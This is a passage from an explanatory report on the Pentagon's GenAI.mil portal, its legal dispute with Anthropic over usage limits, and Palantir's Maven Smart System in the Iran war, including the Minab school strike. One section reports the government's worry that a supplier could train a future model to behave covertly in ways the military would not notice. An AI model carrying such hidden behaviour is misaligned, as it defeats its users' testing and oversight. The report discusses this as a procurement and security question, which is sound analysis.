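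Mazol's two figures are the most useful because he separated occasional users from regular ones. He said 57% of the staff had tried the portal, and 29% of that group, or one in six of the whole workforce, used it in their daily work. But these are officials' statements, and no outside body has checked them.

A high share also does not prove that people find the portal useful. Kliger called the growth in its use "organic" and said the department did not prescribe how people used AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). But Hegseth had told everyone to log in and use it "immediately", and the Navy had made it mandatory. Glassman said staff were "pressurized to use it". He did not expect everyone to use it, because much of the workforce repairs equipment rather than working at a desk.

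### Where did the 80,000 come from?

Officials often compare the portal's use with a baseline of 80,000 users, but they date that figure differently. Michael said in June that the department had 80,000 AI users in December. Mazol dated the figure to the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, when people were using what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Constantin gave it as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch, and attributed the later growth partly to the addition of Gemini.

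Constantin's version cannot be right, because Gemini was on the portal from the first day. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said it had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. Michael and Mazol both seem to have meant people who used the earlier tools, and they disagree only about the date. Mazol's account is more specific, but neither man is known to have published the count behind the number.

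The difference affects how much of the growth is due to the portal. If the department still had only 80,000 users in December 2025, GenAI.mil multiplied the number by about 14 in two months. If the figure dates from eleven months earlier, some of the growth may have come before the portal existed.

### How users reacted

On launch day, staff logged on to find a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI". "We wondered if our computers had been hacked," a senior Army official told DefenseScoop for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. The article draws on interviews with users and experts, most of them anonymous, in the nine days after the launch.

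Many of the complaints were about guidance. The portal linked to online training from the start, but the users said they had received no formal instruction and few rules beyond a ban on personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said the tool had been "shoved into our face" and that he would not use it until someone told him which tasks it was for.

One defense official said people were "furious" that the product did less than NIPRGPT. The official also said Gemini seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages by default, calling this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn this off, but a beginner would not know the setting existed. Google's representative pointed to a document on how the company chose its web sources but did not answer detailed questions.

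The senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had received, perhaps the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company. He drafted an outline and told the model what to include, and it covered points he had not thought of. His superiors were pleased, though he warned that people had to check everything. A reservist who used it to write 60-day training plans found them adequate, but said they lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler.

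Some interviewees worried about riskier uses. They wondered whether a unit should let AI write the safety assessment for a rifle range, and who would be to blame if nobody caught a mistake and someone got hurt. A few feared that young troops would never learn to write such documents themselves.

These interviews show what kinds of problems people had, but not how common those problems were. They also date from the portal's first days, and the department has since added models and training. Michael said that by June 50,000 people had signed up for courses and others were on a waiting list. Those 50,000 were about 3% of the portal's users at the time. In July a CDAO officer taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents, and by September staff could take free live or recorded courses on each of the three products. The office also set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to help units, including the 82nd Airborne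 Division, rework their procedures, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

Training has not made the models reliable. The Marine guidance of late November warns that they can invent references, miscount and misquote. It says that users commonly make the mistake of treating the output as authoritative and that the resulting errors spread into official documents, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

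### Does it save time?

Officials' favourite example of a use for GenAI.mil is drafting reports to Congress. Lawmakers required about 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the GAO. Michael said that an employee could load the relevant papers into the portal and get a draft in five hours instead of 200.

If each of the 1,400 reports took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of those hours, the department would save about 273,000 hours, or roughly 130 full-time jobs. That would be a real help to the small teams that write the reports, but a tiny saving for a workforce of three million. The portal's value therefore depends much more on small time savings in everyday work, such as emails, award nominations and performance reviews.

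Glassman said he asked a short-staffed team to use the portal for a report to Congress, and a week later its members told him the report was their best in five years. He did not name the report, so outsiders cannot judge its quality, and the praise came from the team that wrote it.

Kliger's team gave two more examples. At Navy Recruiting Command, a user built an automated personnel database in three months instead of several years, and expected it to save ten weeks of work a year. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to draft statements of work, which tell contractors what to do, from weeks to hours. This helped the laboratory get $1 million in last-minute funding. These cases are more concrete than Michael's, but officials chose them, and the published account doesn't include the method used to calculate the savings.

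The CDAO is also the only source for its claim that the portal has cut "many tasks from months to days." Glassman said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. The total gain is hard to measure, but the department could time comparable teams on the same kind of report, with and without the portal, and count the errors in each. Hegseth's January strategy tied future funding to measures of effect as well as use, but officials have so far published figures mainly for use.

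### Computing capacity

Every prompt uses computing power, and an agent that works through many steps can use much more than a single question does. Dahut reported no delays or downtime in the portal's first month, but Stanley was more worried about the future. "We don't have the capacity," he said on 22 September, adding that the whole industry had the same problem.

Stanley wanted the department to be "more deliberate" about matching the model to the job, to reduce the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A smaller model can draft an email, for example, with less computing than the most powerful one. The portal currently lets users choose whichever model they prefer, and they have little reason to think about the cost.

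Michael wanted more capacity, and the Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for "AI Arsenal", a plan to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the infrastructure that powers them. The money would pay for far more than GenAI.mil, including the classified work that cannot run on a commercial cloud. Michael feared that a shortage of electricity and local opposition to data centres could still hold the department back.

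## Which companies supply the AI models, and on what terms?

In the summer of 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI, Google and xAI now supply models for GenAI.mil. Anthropic does not, because it refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This formal finding can bar a supplier's products from national security systems. A district court struck down one designation in August, an appeals court upheld the other in September, and Anthropic was still fighting that ruling in November.

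### The contracts of 2025

OpenAI signed in June and the other three companies in July. OpenAI and Anthropic received prototype "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The department uses these agreements to try out technology. If a prototype works, the department can often award a production contract without a new competition.

The Pentagon described the work in broad terms. Its notice of OpenAI's award called for prototypes to help with combat and administration. When the CDAO announced the other three awards, it said the companies would help it develop "agentic" workflows. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating and improving AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). None of these descriptions includes a finished product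 or a number of users, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company delivered what the office wanted.

The $200 million figures are ceilings, the most the department could pay under each agreement. Signing an agreement does not commit the office to spend that much. The office obligates, or legally commits, money usually in stages as it orders work, and pays as the company delivers. When OpenAI signed, the department obligated about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but that total does not show how much the office bought.

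The department also used Claude outside this agreement. In 2024 it began using the model in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Other contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, so removing it would take much more than cancelling one contract.

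### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's usage policy, which customers must accept to use Claude, was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

For a long time the department did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude also received authorisation at IL5, the level GenAI.mil requires.

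The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom the CDAO reports, spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft contract language.

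### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that the military's rules should come from an elected president, the laws Congress passes and the judges who interpret them, rather than from the unelected head of a software company. It also argues that if every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military would have to follow different rules depending on which model it was using. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

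"Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and a commander in an emergency may not have time to find out what a supplier meant by it. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. They were offering some flexibility, but an officer could reasonably hear it as a requirement to ask a company's permission during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of a technology the military depends on.

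Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and knew how it failed, so it had good reason to state that limit in the contract.

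Amodei wrote that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, government agencies can lawfully buy some records of people's movements and online activity from data brokers. Analysts could study only a few people this way, but an AI model could combine the records of millions.

Anthropic had the stronger argument about the current law. A promise to use AI only lawfully rules out less than it seems to. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes restrict searches and wiretaps but leave much of this commercial data available. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, which a secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

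A contract is not necessarily the best remedy. Congress could close the gaps for every supplier at once, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only the users of Claude. The terms were also hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block a prohibited use and had to rely on the department to keep its word. This weakens the claim that the company held a veto, but it also means that the limits gave the public only modest protection.

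### From negotiation to designation

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed them with The New York Times on 12 February. By then the press was covering the private talks, which annoyed both sides.

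Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that the government needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

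Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

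Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

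### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had sent it two letters, each based on a different law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The cases went to different courts and had different outcomes.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
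|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| What followed | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, still undecided on 20 November |

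MeriTalk reported that the early rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers might plant malicious code or faulty parts. Lin concluded that openly refusing a contract term is quite different from that kind of sabotage.

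On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the model does not change by itself. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. A week later Michael's next statement omitted the warning about a shutdown.

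The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training it to behave in ways the department would not notice. This is a more serious technical worry, because testers cannot try every situation in which a model will be used, so any customer must partly trust the company that trained it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so only the government's distrust of Anthropic distinguished the company from its rivals.

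The evidence for that distrust was thin. Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive asked another software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. He identified nothing the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it. Michael's memo relied mainly on Anthropic's public statements, which he described as "increasingly hostile". Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic a chance to respond before the punishment took effect.

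The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth was supposed to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin also pointed to the government's continued dealings with the company. In April, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. Lin wrote that the defendants "do not submit any evidence explaining why" the government would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

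The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also said the department could choose any supplier. Amodei had offered several times to help it switch to another. The department could have let the talks fail and bought other models without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

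The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

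In September Katsas and Rao ruled for the government, and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude was a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

The rulings may differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The 2018 act covers sabotage by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the wording cannot explain why the appeals judges also rejected the constitutional arguments that Lin had accepted. The two courts disagreed about how closely judges should examine a secretary's reasons when he invokes national security.

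The appeals ruling had more practical effect, because either designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems. Michael had already written on X in early September, after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Anthropic then asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

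The San Francisco case may also continue. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said another appeal was expected after Lin's August decision.

### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier. He told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over it. His claim suggests that Google, OpenAI and xAI had not made the same demands by then, though he was negotiating with Anthropic and had reason to make it look isolated.

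OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement covered the department's classified networks. He also said it reflected two principles: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

These sound like the limits for which the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, but the two sets differed largely in their source. Altman said that the department already accepted both principles and that its laws and policies reflected them, so OpenAI could agree to lawful use and still announce limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even where the law didn't impose them. If the department changed its policy on autonomous weapons, Anthropic's wording would still have forbidden using Claude in them, but it is less certain that OpenAI's would have done the same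 for its models.

OpenAI also planned to rely on technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these a "safety layer," dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater," and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was writing about a direct competitor on the day Anthropic lost its government business, so the memo is weak evidence about how OpenAI's safeguards work. In principle, the safeguards could block a prohibited request when a user makes it, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. That depends on who controls the safeguards and whether the department can have them removed.

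The agreements for classified work did not immediately give the department a replacement for Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### What the dispute cost the office

The department had until 1 September, 180 days from 5 March, to remove Claude. In late August a government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The delay of about a month suggests replacing the model was harder than Hegseth's promise of a "seamless transition" implied, although Lin's injunction may also have slowed the work.

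Contractors' trade associations told Lin that members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced having to redesign products they sold to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the government's measures took full effect.

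Claude already had IL5 authorisation when GenAI.mil opened and might have been added early, but the dispute kept it out, and staff had only Gemini for almost nine months. The dispute probably did not cause the rest of the wait for a second model, since ChatGPT had to go through months of security testing, according to Defense One.

An unnamed official told Vincent in August that the department would keep building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. The months spent replacing Claude are a good argument for that policy, since it is easier to drop one model when the software can work with several. But the department narrowed its own choice by excluding one of the four companies it had picked in 2025, and other suppliers now know what may happen if they refuse its terms.

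Offering three models on one portal also only partly reduces the department's dependence on each supplier. If the department had a dispute with Google, users could take a single question to ChatGPT or Grok within minutes, but they might have to rebuild any agents they had made with Google's Agent Designer.

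## What does the Maven Smart System do, and how well does it work?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is Palantir's software platform for finding targets and planning strikes. It puts data from many sources on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets and carries each proposed strike through to approval. Good evidence shows that it makes targeting staff faster, but there is much less evidence on how often they choose the wrong target when using it. The American military used it heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a strike hit a school, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its findings on what went wrong.

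### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in 2017 and chose a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to run it. Military drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were filming more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

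Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir joined soon afterwards and became the main industry partner. Maven's developers labelled data, built models and collected users' comments all at once, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. In most Pentagon programs, one organisation finishes its part before the next begins.

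The platform took shape at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose troops deploy at short notice. The Army had first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with Maven, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with the units that fire weapons, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, and Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, agreed. From 2020 they tested the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software every 90 days. At least 21 companies contributed, and Palantir became the main supplier of the interface.

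"Maven" still refers to the whole program, which includes the AI models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models' results alongside other data. The distinction matters for tracing faults, which may lie in a recognition model, the platform, or a database that the platform only reads.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. CSIS and Probasco describe the main steps that could make the launcher a target, though Probasco left out operational details because the military was still using the system.

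Besides the video, the platform receives satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Analysts had previously consulted separate systems, and some worked from printouts.

A computer-vision model then searches the video. Developers train these models on images in which people have labelled the objects, so the model learns which patterns usually go with each label. When the model detects something that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. The label may be wrong, so the analyst decides whether it is right, and can choose a different algorithm or switch one off.

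MSS adds the detection to a map that also shows other sensors' reports, friendly forces and civilian populations. Each user sees only what their role and clearance allow. Staff then decide whether to nominate the launcher as a target. They must confirm what it is and where it is, establish that they can lawfully attack it, and rank it against other targets. Staff make these legal and military judgements, while the software gathers the information and passes the file from one person to the next.

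If they go ahead, another algorithm suggests aircraft, artillery or missiles for the strike and ranks them. Staff can compare how soon each could hit the launcher, how far away it is and whether it has enough fuel, and then choose one. The request goes up the chain of command, and once it is approved, a user can send the order from the same screen. Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

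After the strike, drones and satellites photograph the result, and the platform can store the damage assessment. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's report for CNN, says analysts assess the damage in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, specialists, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

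People make the formal decisions at every step, but the software influences those decisions by drawing attention to some objects and ranking some weapons above others. If the model misses a launcher, staff may never consider it.

Planners can also put fixed sites, such as naval bases, on target lists before a war by using records in military databases, some of them decades old. This doesn't require a model to spot anything in live video. The quality of the list depends mainly on whether somebody has kept the records up to date.

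### Where language models come in

Palantir has also added large language models to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform software. Analysts can ask questions in ordinary language instead of searching through menus. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

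CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe more specific tools. Maven Threads lets staff analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools. Another tool helps officials work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies and can speed up the paperwork. Those rules, which the tool doesn't change, had been an obstacle in the CDAO's command-and-control experiments.

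Until 2026 the model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on the classified networks where MSS runs. U.S. officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude worked with MSS and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, and that it did not directly create targets. An officer still had to decide whether a point of interest was a target, but the points Claude helped identify could become targets.

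An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that language models make it five times as fast again. Together, the two figures imply a 50-fold increase in speed. CSIS repeats the claim without saying which tasks the official timed or how many mistakes the faster teams made.

The department has since ordered its organisations to remove Claude. When CSIS wrote its explainer, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude in MSS. The new model will need its own tests, because two models can leave out different details when they summarise the same reports.

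### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence on staffing comes from Probasco's case study. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched soldiers and developers at one exercise. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had performed as well as the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in U.S. military history.

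The result is impressive, but the comparison was not controlled. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was practising and had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in sensors and networks. Probasco wanted to explain how the Army had developed the software, and she did not publish the measure of performance or any error rates.

Her account also suggests that much of the gain had little to do with recognising objects. Army units that coordinate artillery had lacked easy access to satellite data, and they had collected information, matched weapons to targets and obtained permission largely by hand. Software that connected these steps would have saved a lot of work even if analysts had still marked every object themselves.

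The recognition models were less dependable. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed. It still worked, and the developers were able to improve it for different conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had fallen. Probasco gives no detection rates, so her study doesn't show how much accuracy fell or how the models compared with human analysts.

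The operators' reaction is encouraging in one respect, because they knew the software well enough to notice when it was failing. Many had been sceptical from the start. But they trained alongside developers who could explain and fix faults. A newly trained user at a busy headquarters may not recognise the signs of failure.

Later exercises focused on speed and connecting more weapons. C4ISRNet reported in 2024 that the corps could pass on a target in under a minute. In a Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2025, an artillery brigade practised loading a mobile rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while its crew received targeting data through MSS, so the crew could prepare to fire soon after landing. These exercises showed that the connections worked, but the published accounts do not include figures on how often the targets were correct.

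### 13,000 targets in Iran

Officials have been unusually open about using MSS against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The American military's use of MSS is therefore well established, but the evidence for Israel's use of it is weaker, since the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed that claim to five people familiar with the matter.

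U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before MSS, according to CSIS. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days and described this as "using AI at scale."

These figures average about 460 targets a day for the first 12 days and 290 a day for the rest of the period. The fall is not surprising, since planners had prepared target lists for the opening strikes. The pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how well Iran could defend itself. The military could keep up a very large campaign with MSS, but the totals don't show how much smaller the campaign would have been without the system.

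The Iran figures are consistent with the tenfold gain that Central Command had earlier reported to the GAO. But they too measure only output, so the total includes any strikes on the wrong building.

The military may also have used MSS in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in early 2026. CSIS cites reports that the military used Claude in the operation. The reports mention a Palantir system but do not specify whether it was MSS.

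### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International (2026) identified a wall between the two and people in front of the school in satellite images from December 2025.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children.

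The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the school strike. Cohen's sources said the first two stages of the damage assessment, which analysts completed within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. An official told NPR that a preliminary assessment also found the U.S. at fault and led to a formal investigation, according to a report published by Michigan Public (2026).

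Several news organisations have traced the mistake to old intelligence. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the military's official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. The building came up for review several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

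Commanders may have had another chance to catch the mistake. Cohen's sources said that senior officers bypassed warnings from the military's systems that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

MSS's role is less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still described the school as an IRGC facility, and MSS recommended it as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked the missing assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the role of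 the specialists' team.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that a common kind of human error was more likely. The two accounts are compatible, because if the record was already wrong, MSS did not create the mistake but may have passed it on quickly and made it look more trustworthy. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

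The investigation remained secret. Lawmakers said the general officer in charge submitted a first version to Central Command in April. In May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the full inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Democratic senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

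By early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. A U.S. official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not happen at the same time. One of Cohen's other sources disagreed. An independent investigation made sense because the agencies that would normally do the work may have contributed to the mistake. But Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, so commanders still planning strikes could not learn from it.

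Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. MSS can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and check targets more thoroughly before a strike.

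These changes address the problem that seems to have mattered most in Minab. A warning on the same screen as the target is harder to miss than a note in a separate tool. But MSS still cannot correct the official databases, and a better warning will not help if a commander bypasses it.

### Does faster work leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of MSS argue that its speed improves decisions. Cukor said before this technology, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does most of the collecting, analysts have far more time for analysis. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

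The argument is plausible for a single target, because an analyst who no longer has to search several systems for a launcher's location can spend the time checking whether the launcher is a decoy. But CSIS gives no measurements of rigour or judgement, and its explainer relies partly on documents from Palantir, which sells the system.

Critics worry that commanders will use the time MSS saves to attack more targets, until human review becomes a formality. The corps' ambitions partly support this concern. Army leaders hoped MSS would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people worked on nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A person could dismiss an obvious false detection in that time, but could not find out whether a former barracks has become a school.

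The figure was a goal, and many decisions take little thought. The first day in Iran also does not prove that reviewers had only seconds for each target, because planners had drawn up lists in advance. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the school was on lists of "verified targets". Reviewers apparently had years to discover the mistake, which suggests that slow review can also be dangerous when the records are bad.

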